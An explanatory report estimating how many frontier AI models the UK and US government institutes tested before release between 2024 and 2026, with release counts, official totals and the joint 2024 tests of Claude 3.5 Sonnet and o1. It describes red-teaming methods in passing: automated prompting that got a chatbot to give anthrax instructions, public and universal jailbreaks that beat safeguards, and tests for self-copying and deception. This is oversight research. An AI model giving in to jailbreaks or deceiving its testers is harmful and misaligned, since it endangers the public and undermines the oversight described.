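# How many frontier AI models were tested by governments before release, 2024 to 2026

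## What government testing before release is and who does it

In government pre-deployment testing, a state body examines a new artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. The tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Testers look for abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. They also try to bypass the safeguards, which are the training and filters developers use to keep users from accessing those abilities.

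Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the publicly known testing. Neither publishes a full list of the models it has examined, so outsiders have to estimate what share of new models were tested by a government before release.

### How a test runs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the fullest public account of the procedure. Because a launch may be close, the institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments before the model arrives. It also drafts the report in advance, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make. Staff still have to adapt their prompts and tools to the new model during the test.

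The developer then gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Ideally the institute gets both the version customers will receive and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions but lacks the training that makes it refuse dangerous ones. The institute also wants to be able to switch the surrounding filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the institute's own examples. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it knows how, and a user who later finds a way round the refusal gets whatever the model knows. American testers work in a similar way. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced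 or removed safeguards. They don't always do so, and a test of the customer version alone is less thorough.

In February 2024, the UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, listed four areas of testing in *AI Safety Institute*: misuse, above all in chemistry, biology and cyber-attacks; effects on society; autonomous action, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or deceive people; and the strength of the safeguards. CAISI concentrates on capabilities relevant to national security.

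The cheapest method is a set of questions. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK body was then called, compared a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A second language model can mark such answers against a rubric that specialists have written. To test hacking, staff give the model a set of tools and hide a "flag" in a target computer for the model to find. Specialists also test models by hand. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts pressing a chatbot for instructions on making anthrax. It refused at first, but eventually complied after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The slowest studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as web search.

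The institute arranges these methods in tiers. The first tier, automated tests, takes a few days, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. If the tests reveal a jump in a worrying ability, another one to two weeks of partly manual work follows, and a serious finding there can lead to several weeks of expert attacks and studies with human subjects. In 2024 the institute called this scheme a work in progress and did not know how far a reassuring first-tier result could replace the more intensive tests. A count of models "tested before release" can therefore include some that received a few days of automated questions and others that received many weeks of expert work.

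The model a government tests may differ from the one released. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so to gain time the institute was considering doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the final one. The institute said that how similar they need to be was an open scientific question.

Government testers send their findings to the developer before release if the timetable allows. The leader of the British red team (a group that plays the attacker) told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses and then report back. In the United States, officials from other agencies may join the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

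The developer alone decides whether to release a model. Unlike the approval process for a medicine, a government test cannot block a release, so a company can launch a model immediately after receiving an alarming report. The AI Safety Institute said in its 2024 statement that it is "not a regulator" and that it offers a "secondary check". It also said that it does not aim to declare any system safe and is not responsible for what companies choose to release.

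### The two institutes and their names

The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce set up in 2023. When Hogarth arrived that June, the responsible department employed a single AI researcher. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute that November. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and roughly 100 employees in total by May 2026. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

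Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in April 2024 the two countries agreed to test models jointly. The AI Security Institute dates the first published results of that partnership to late 2024, for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The latest name followed from a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). On its website, NIST now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the record from 2025 and 2026 uses CAISI.

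The American body has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that politics will now influence the centre's findings. Others expect that being closer to the president will make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded.

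Participation began as voluntary in both countries. Under President Biden, American developers agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. Agreements with individual companies set the terms in 2024 and again in 2026. In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in October 2025 how making such tests compulsory would affect public safety. Kanishka Narayan, the junior technology minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute tests models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers".

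### From Bletchley to the first tests

In the summer of 2023, before the government testing institutes existed, Rishi Sunak announced at London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*).

The broader agreement dates from 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ten countries and the European Union took part in a session on testing, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration, but neither its government nor any Chinese developer was listed as a participant in this session. Hogarth later said that nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before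 and after release. The UK government presented the agreement as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models are safe.

*Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement on the testing session at Bletchley, records that participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and agreed that potentially harmful capabilities should be tested both before and after deployment. They named no models, set no minimum period of access, and did not settle whether testers would get a version without safeguards, so a company could take part in the Bletchley process in good faith and still give testers very little.

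On 5 February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had started testing unreleased models from leading companies. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, repeated the Chancellor's spring Budget announcement that the institute had tested a frontier model before its deployment. The report did not identify the model or its maker. Hogarth wrote in it of "real engagement" from the leading companies and promised to share more in due course.

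Outside observers complained in 2024 that the companies were hardly using independent evaluators before release. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, although many people in the field assumed it had standing access to the big laboratories' unreleased models. Google DeepMind was the only developer publicly known to have recently shared models with an evaluator before deployment. It had let outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, test Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only with safety training in place and without the ability to fine-tune them.

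The companies had some reasons for limiting access. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of leaks. The critics found the first reason puzzling, since it should not be hard to share the ordinary programming interface and a version of the model without safeguards.

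It is difficult to say who was right about early 2024, because the critics could count only the tests that had been disclosed, and the institute said it was doing work it would not describe. The complaint does show that, more than six months after Bletchley, a careful outsider could not confirm that OpenAI or Anthropic had put any new model through a government test before release. The joint British and American results on models from both companies came out in November and December 2024.

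### Government testers and private ones

Developers report the safety tests of a new model in a document usually called a system card, which often lists government institutes alongside private evaluators. The private evaluators include METR (formerly ARC Evals) and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. A card that mentions only private evaluators is no evidence of a government test. Nor is a card that mentions only individual specialists invited by the developer, who often probe a model for a few hours and without the standard test suites that an institute spends months building.

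Government and private testing overlap. METR and Apollo both supplied material for the UK AI Security Institute's demonstrations at Bletchley, and the institute had 22 partner organisations by February 2024. Much of the case for independent testing applies to private evaluators too, since they can also check a company's claims and find holes in its safeguards. The advantage that the institute attributed only to state bodies was in national security, where government testers can draw on expertise and information that others lack. Some of the institute's staff come from the intelligence agencies, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. A private evaluator with excellent biologists cannot compare a model's answers with what an intelligence service knows about an actual weapons programme.

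### Why no official list exists

Google DeepMind gave the British government's institute access to Gemini 3 before release. Asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, the minister declined in January 2026 to give "a running commentary" on tests or access, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister added that the institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities permit.

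Both reasons have some merit. Competitors who learn that an institute has received a model can infer that a launch is coming, so the institute gives code names to each main company and each pre-release exercise, and limits access to people on named lists. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to pass. But the question was about models already on the market, and a yes or no for each would have revealed nothing about how the tests worked. The remaining explanation is probably that testing is voluntary, since the institute depends on companies' goodwill and has little to gain from publicly identifying those that stayed away.

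By August 2026, members of the US Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. CAISI still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks ("uplift"), on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027. Even a complete list of the models CAISI has evaluated would not match the list of releases, because some of those models remain unreleased.

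The only evidence is what developers and institutes choose to disclose. A test counts as confirmed when a developer or institute has said publicly that it took place before release and has named the government body. If neither has said anything, the model may have been tested for weeks under a code name, or it may not have been tested by any government.

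## Release lists: how many frontier models came out, and how to count them

Calculating the share of new models that governments tested before release requires a list of new models, and existing lists differ widely. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, a chart drawn from a release tracker, counts 55 language models from ten developers in 2024 and 84 in 2025. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a 2026 blog post, counts only 44 from five developers between early 2023 and mid-2026, because it includes only releases its author considered major. The same number of government tests would therefore be a much larger share of the second list than of the first.

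The count used here is at least 102 releases from January 2024 to early December 2026. It covers twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

### Where the dates come from

The best single source is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and the table behind it gives the developer, release date and score of each model up to 13 August 2026. The table includes only models Epoch has scored, so it omits xAI's Grok 4.1 and lists only one model from Amazon and only the small Phi models from Microsoft.

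Epoch AI also has a stricter definition of "frontier". The *Overview* of its model database defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This rule is hard to apply because developers mostly don't publish their compute. A table that Epoch AI published in 2026 has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5 and marks the one for GPT-5 as "speculative".

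The release dates for mid-August to 8 October 2026 come from DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a software vendor's running notes on new models. It is a weaker source. When DemandSphere checked all 18 of its OpenAI entries in September, it found errors in nine, mostly in prices and technical limits. Its release dates are usually within a few days of Epoch's, but the two differ by 19 days for GPT-5.3 Codex.

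The count for the last two months relies on scattered announcements. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notes for programmers, gives release dates for the Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among recent releases. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a report on GPT-6.2 Astra dated 17 November, so the model was out by then. The count for the nine developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stops at 8 October, so it is too low for late 2026.

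A single model can have several release dates. Epoch gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and made it generally available 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). GPT-6 Astra went to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September and to paying users over the following days (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). If a government tested a model between two such dates, whether the test came before release depends on which date is used. The dates used here are Epoch's where it has one, and otherwise the first day on which outside customers are known to have had the model.

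### What counts as one release

The wide count takes in every new flagship-class, general-purpose model, which needs some rules about versions.

Models that a developer launches together as one family count as one release, as with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, or GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. A mid-size model launched on its own, such as Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-6 Sol, counts separately. The count excludes small and fast versions, which developers sell under names like mini, nano, Haiku, Luna and Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen is one of these. The count also excludes Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, because both companies published these downloadable models alongside much stronger flagships. It also leaves out image, video and voice models, and models built for one field. A coding model counts only if it outscored its developer's earlier general models on Epoch's index, as GPT-5.3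 Codex did.

Two configurations of the same model count once. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to their system card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. A government that tested Mythos 5 would therefore have learned what Fable 5 can do, but not how well Fable 5's extra safeguards work. The higher-accuracy "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models also count with the model they belong to.

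Updates released under an old name are the hardest to classify. The wide count includes one if it raised the model's score on Epoch's index by at least three points, about what the leading models gain in eleven weeks. That excludes OpenAI's two 2024 revisions of GPT-4o, which hardly changed its score, and includes Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained more than four points. The threshold is a judgement call, and others have drawn the line elsewhere. DemandSphere left out DeepSeek's August 2026 update of V4 Pro as a refresh whose gains no third party had replicated. It counts here because Epoch's data from 1 September put it almost six points above the original.

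Finally, a model counts even if only selected customers can use it, provided the developer has announced it. This rule includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners in April 2026. It excludes Gemini 3.5 Pro, which had still not been released in September, although some of Google's cloud customers had tried it in a limited preview.

### Releases per half-year and the gaps between them

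| Developer | Jan–Jun 2024 | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–early Dec 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Other nine (to 8 October 2026) | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 56 |
| All twelve | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 27 | 25 | 102 |

The totals are 21 releases in 2024, 29 in 2025 and at least 52 in 2026. Some of that growth probably comes from gaps in the lists, because Epoch's table has no Moonshot model before July 2025 and no Z.ai model from 2024. But the combined releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the table covers much better, also rose from 8 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

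The median number of days between consecutive releases fell at all three companies. Each gap below is counted in the year it ended.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 59 | 49 | 53 |
| Anthropic | 118 | 75 | 24 | 49 |
| Google | 133 | 134 | 67 | 113 |

Each 2024 figure is based on only one or two gaps between releases. Anthropic's figures leave out Mythos Preview because Epoch's table has no date for it, and OpenAI's assume that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, the latest possible date. Even so, Anthropic went from releasing a new model about every four months in 2024 to about every three and a half weeks in 2026, a change too big to be an accident of counting.

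Google's pace depends heavily on the rule about small models. By the wide count, it released nothing for 223 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. During that time it shipped four Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, 2026). If the Flash models and Hydrogen counted, Google's median gap for 2026 would be 28 days instead of 67. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1 on Epoch's index in August, against 154.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for a while the wide count excluded the most capable model Google offered. Excluding small variants keeps the list manageable, but in Google's case it also leaves out real advances.

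*Plotting AI model release cadence* tested a remark by the researcher Ethan Mollick that only Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases, and concluded in mid-2026 that only two of its five developers were doing so. For Google, that conclusion is now out of date. In July, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the company was aiming for "releasing models almost at a monthly cadence". That autumn it released three Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon and Neon, within seven weeks, the last on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). According to Releasebot, Google will redirect requests for Argon to Carbon from 15 December, only 76 days after Argon's release.

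GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

### The wide count and the narrow count

The narrow count includes only releases that were more capable than anything the same developer had released before, which is 80 of the 102 in the wide count. It excludes the rest because a government institute with limited staff might reasonably skip a model weaker than one it has already examined. In the list below, a dagger marks the releases in the narrow count.

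| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o†, o1-preview†, o1† | GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3†, GPT-5†, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2† | GPT-5.3 Codex†, GPT-5.4†, GPT-5.5†, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra†, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra† |
| Anthropic | Claude 3†, Claude 3.5 Sonnet†, its October update† | Claude 3.7 Sonnet†, Claude 4†, Opus 4.1†, Sonnet 4.5†, Opus 4.5† | Opus 4.6†, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview†, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5†, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1†, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2† |
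| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro†, its September update† | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro†, 3 Pro† | Gemini 3.1 Pro†, 4 Argon†, 4 Carbon†, 4 Neon† |
| xAI | Grok-2† | Grok 3†, Grok 4† | Grok 4.20†, 4.3, 4.5†, 4.6†, 4.7† |
| Meta | Llama 3†, 3.1†, 3.2, 3.3 | Llama 4† | Muse Spark†, 1.1†, 1.2†, 1.3† |
| Microsoft | none listed | none listed | MAI-Thinking-1† |
| Amazon | Nova Pro† | none listed | none listed |
| Mistral | Large†, Mixtral 8x22B†, Large 2† | Medium 3† | Medium 3.5†, Large 4† |
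| DeepSeek | V2†, V3† | R1†, V3 update, V3.2† | V4 Pro†, its August update† |
| Alibaba | Qwen2†, Qwen2.5† | Qwen2.5-Max†, Qwen3†, its July update†, Qwen3-Max | Qwen 3.5 Plus†, 3.6 Plus†, 3.6 Max, 3.7-Max†, 3.7-Plus, 3.8 Max† |
| Moonshot | none listed | Kimi K2†, K2 Thinking† | Kimi K2.5†, K2.6†, K3†, K2.8 |
| Z.ai | none listed | GLM-4.6†, 4.7† | GLM-5†, 5.1†, 5.2†, 5.3† |

For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, the narrow count rises from 8 releases in 2024 to 10 in 2025 and 14 in 2026, while the wide count triples. A good part of the extra testing work that faster releases might create therefore comes from models that did not extend their developer's frontier.

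Several of the daggers are debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol misses the narrow count because its score of 161.1 is slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's, though well above the standard GPT-5.5's. Epoch also recalculates its scores as results come in. Fable 5 is just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in one of Epoch's 2026 tables and just ahead in a later one.

Epoch's table has no scores for models released after 13 August, so the daggers on later models are based on other evidence, which is sometimes conflicting. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison noted that the two models were level at 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put Astra at 169 on Epoch's own index, about eight points above Sol, and on that basis Astra belongs in the narrow count.

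Models available only to selected customers also affect the count. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each scored higher than any earlier Claude model in Epoch's table, so someone considering only publicly available models would add both to the narrow count. But Anthropic says both came after a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which its partners could already use.

Anthropic's releases from June to November 2026 show how much the total depends on how models are counted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Epoch's November newsletter dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November and gives it a record score of 174. Each of the three Fable models also has a Mythos version, so these eight models become eleven if the Mythos versions are counted separately. Zvi Mowshowitz's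 *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) covers the latest pair.

Counting every product name gives 11 releases. Treating Fable and Mythos as one model reduces that to 8, and leaving out the small Haiku 5.5 gives the wide count of 7. The narrow count includes only the 3 Fable models. If a government had tested just those three, it would have tested 100% of releases by the narrow count, 43% by the wide count and 38% with Haiku included. A tester would also have far more time between releases by the narrow count. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that, while the median gap in the wide count is 24 days.

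The narrow count of 3 would rise to 5 if near-ties counted as advances. Epoch scored Opus 5 at 161.6 and Fable 5 at 162.5, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely, and Opus 5 cost half as much to use. DemandSphere notes that Anthropic positioned Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

Which count is better depends on what the testing is for. If the aim is to discover dangerous new abilities before anyone outside the company can use them, the narrow count is right. But a cheaper model gives many more people access to an existing ability, possibly with different safeguards, and testing might show that a developer has ranked its own models wrongly. Sonnet 5.5 beat the larger Opus 5.5 on one test of computer work, 70.6% to 66.4%, at half the price. The wide count is therefore the main denominator, with the narrow count as a check on it.

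### Four grades and two bounds

Each release on the list gets one of four grades, according to the public evidence that a government tested it before release.

- Confirmed test: the developer or the institute has publicly named the government tester.
- Reported: only the press has said that a test took place, or the developer mentions government testers without naming the body.
- Known untested: there is positive evidence that no government tested the model before release, such as a statement that the institutes first got access after the launch.
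- No public evidence: nobody has said anything either way.

A release counts as known untested only if there is evidence that no government tested it beforehand. Institutes don't announce every test, so a release whose system card doesn't mention one is listed under "no public evidence".

The grades give a lower and an upper bound on the share of releases that were tested. The lower bound is *C*/*N*, where *C* is the number of confirmed tests and *N* is the number of all releases. The upper bound is (*N* − *U*)/*N*, where *U* is the number of releases known to be untested, so it counts releases of unknown status as tested.

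In an invented case of 20 releases, 9 have a confirmed test, 2 have only a press report, 3 are known to be untested and 6 have no public evidence. The lower bound on the share tested is 9/20, or 45%, and the upper bound is 17/20, or 85%. The 40-point gap comes from the 8 releases whose status is uncertain. Accepting the two press reports would raise the lower bound to 55%.

The upper bound is correct only if governments tested every model whose developer didn't mention a test, which is hard to believe. Companies usually have a reason to mention government testing, since it makes them look careful. The true share is therefore probably closer to the lower bound, although confidentiality makes it impossible to say how much closer.

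Adding obscure releases to the list widens the range. If the invented case also included 10 small models that nobody had said anything about, the lower bound would fall to 9/30 (30%) and the upper bound would rise to 27/30 (90%), although the governments had done nothing differently.

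## What the institutes say they have tested

Calculating a lower bound on the share of models tested requires the number that governments examined before release, which neither institute publishes. Both have published larger and vaguer totals, which ministers and officials often quote, but dividing those totals by the number of releases would not give a reliable lower bound.

### The official totals

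The UK institute gave its first total in November 2024, when its report *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) said it had "conducted evaluations on 16 models". On 28 October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested "over 30 models from leading AI companies" since November 2023. That December, the institute's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) gave a similar figure, "more than 30 of the world's most advanced models".

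On 28 April 2026, six months after the October answer, Narayan again gave the figure as "over 30". The institute had examined at least two more models since October, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, so the figure was probably not being updated, although "over 30" would still be true of a much higher total.

In its 5 May 2026 announcement of CAISI's new agreements with developers, NIST wrote that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models "that remain unreleased". "Such" refers to a sentence that covers tests before and after release and "other research".

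The UK institute has never said that it tested all thirty models before release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the institute's first two years of testing, concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The institute did not exist until November 2023, so it must have tested the oldest of them long after their release. It also wrote that it had access before public release "in some cases", without saying how many. The wide count has 50 releases for 2024 and 2025 together. The institute's share would be at least 60% if it tested all thirty models before release and all were on that list, but 20% if only ten of them met both conditions.

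The thirty models also may not all be among the fifty releases. The institute tests some open-source models to see how far they lag behind the leading models, and the thirty may include small models that the wide count leaves out.

CAISI's figure is even harder to use because it counts evaluations rather than models. A model tested both before and after launch could count twice, so forty evaluations could cover forty models or only twenty. The American institute said in 2024 that it planned such follow-up tests. Its total also includes models that were still unreleased in May 2026, which don't appear on any list of releases. The British and American totals can't be added together because the two institutes tested some of the same models.

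A list of the models tested would settle most of the count, but the British government refused to give one in January and kept to that refusal when MPs asked about xAI's Grok. In February, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, said only that the institute "regularly" tests models across the leading companies, and gave no more detail in March.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an article from early 2026, reports that the institute evaluated 22 anonymised models in 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, which exposed more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Beaumont attributes the same 62,000 to an exercise with the security company Gray Swan. The 22 are therefore probably the models in that exercise, and the number can't be used as the institute's total.

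### Does the UK institute test every system?

Leung has reportedly gone further than these totals and said that the institute tests every system. That can't be true of testing before release, because the institute itself said it does this "in some cases". It also warned in the same publication that its results might not include all recent models.

Later events also count against it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September 2026 that the UK institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

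One possible explanation is that a qualifier was dropped. The institute says it has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for "every single system we've tested". The New York Times similarly wrote of major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested. Without "we've tested", the institute's statement about how often its attacks succeed could be misread as a claim about how many models it tests.

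The weaker claim that the institute eventually examines every leading developer's main models is more believable, because it can test any public model without the developer's help. But this report counts only tests done before release.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The first two full evaluations that either government published are much better evidence than the totals, because they name the model, the testers and the timing. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI (since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November. This was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of a model before release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published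 *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December.

Both tests took place before release, during what the institutes describe as a limited period of early access. The institutes say they gave each developer their findings before the launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also names both institutes as pre-deployment testers, as does OpenAI's system card for o1, which does not include the results.

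"Joint" meant that each institute ran its own tests and that they compared methods and findings. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also attacked Claude's safeguards. For o1, the US institute had help from specialists at the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

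Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools it can use and a record of its steps so far. The model proposes a command, which the software runs on an isolated virtual computer. The software then adds the output to the record and prompts the model again, until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at a challenge and got credit if at least one succeeded. The testers reasoned that a real attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't.

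Before the full run, staff tried the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and corrected prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance. They then compared the new model with others already on the market. If a new model is no better at hacking than those, releasing it probably adds little danger.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
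|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level tasks from 47 hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

"Apprentice" means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the machine-learning test, 0% means the model made no improvement, and 100% means it matched the best human result.

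Neither model was a large advance by these measures. The clearest improvement was o1's 45% on the American hacking challenges. It solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had. Its ten-point lead over the best comparison model amounts to only four challenges out of forty, and the standard error on o1's score was eight points.

The US and UK institutes both ran biology tests, but only the US institute published its results. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, Claude scored below human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. With bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The tools also raised o1's scores.

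Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers wrote that users could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards in the version they had. Anthropic was free to release the model despite these results, and it did.

A count that treats "tested" as a yes-or-no question leaves out the limits of these tests. In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had examined an early version for a short time, at a cost far below what a human would have charged for the same tasks. They had also tuned their tools mainly to Claude to reduce the risk of underrating it.

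US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the version of o1 they received often failed to call its tools properly or format its answers, and that it lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. The testers built workarounds but made no claims about how any other version would perform. UK AISI added that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Only two of its 47 challenges were at expert level, and none required the skill of a state's hackers.

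Comparing the two technical exercises suggests that their scores are fragile. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in November. In December, as a comparison model for o1, it scored 46% on a set of tasks of the same size and make-up. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the testing. There were only 13 tasks at this level, so ten points is little more than one task. The o1 report also gives two different scores for o1 on these tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's website gives 36%.

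On the institutes' own named publications alone, the lower bound for 2024 is 2 of 21 releases, or about 10%.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK institute then published less about individual models and more about the field as a whole. One exception came in November 2025, when it described tests of whether three Claude models behaved as their developer intended. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's dated list of publications, mentions "a pre-release snapshot" of Opus 4.5, which confirms that the institute tested that model before release. The same entry lists Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 without the words "pre-release", so it's unclear when the institute tested those two.

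The Trends Report of 18 December 2025 pools results from more than 30 systems. In late 2023 the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and two years later they completed about half. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to finish any task that would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. The success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. In one study, people without scientific training who had help from a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

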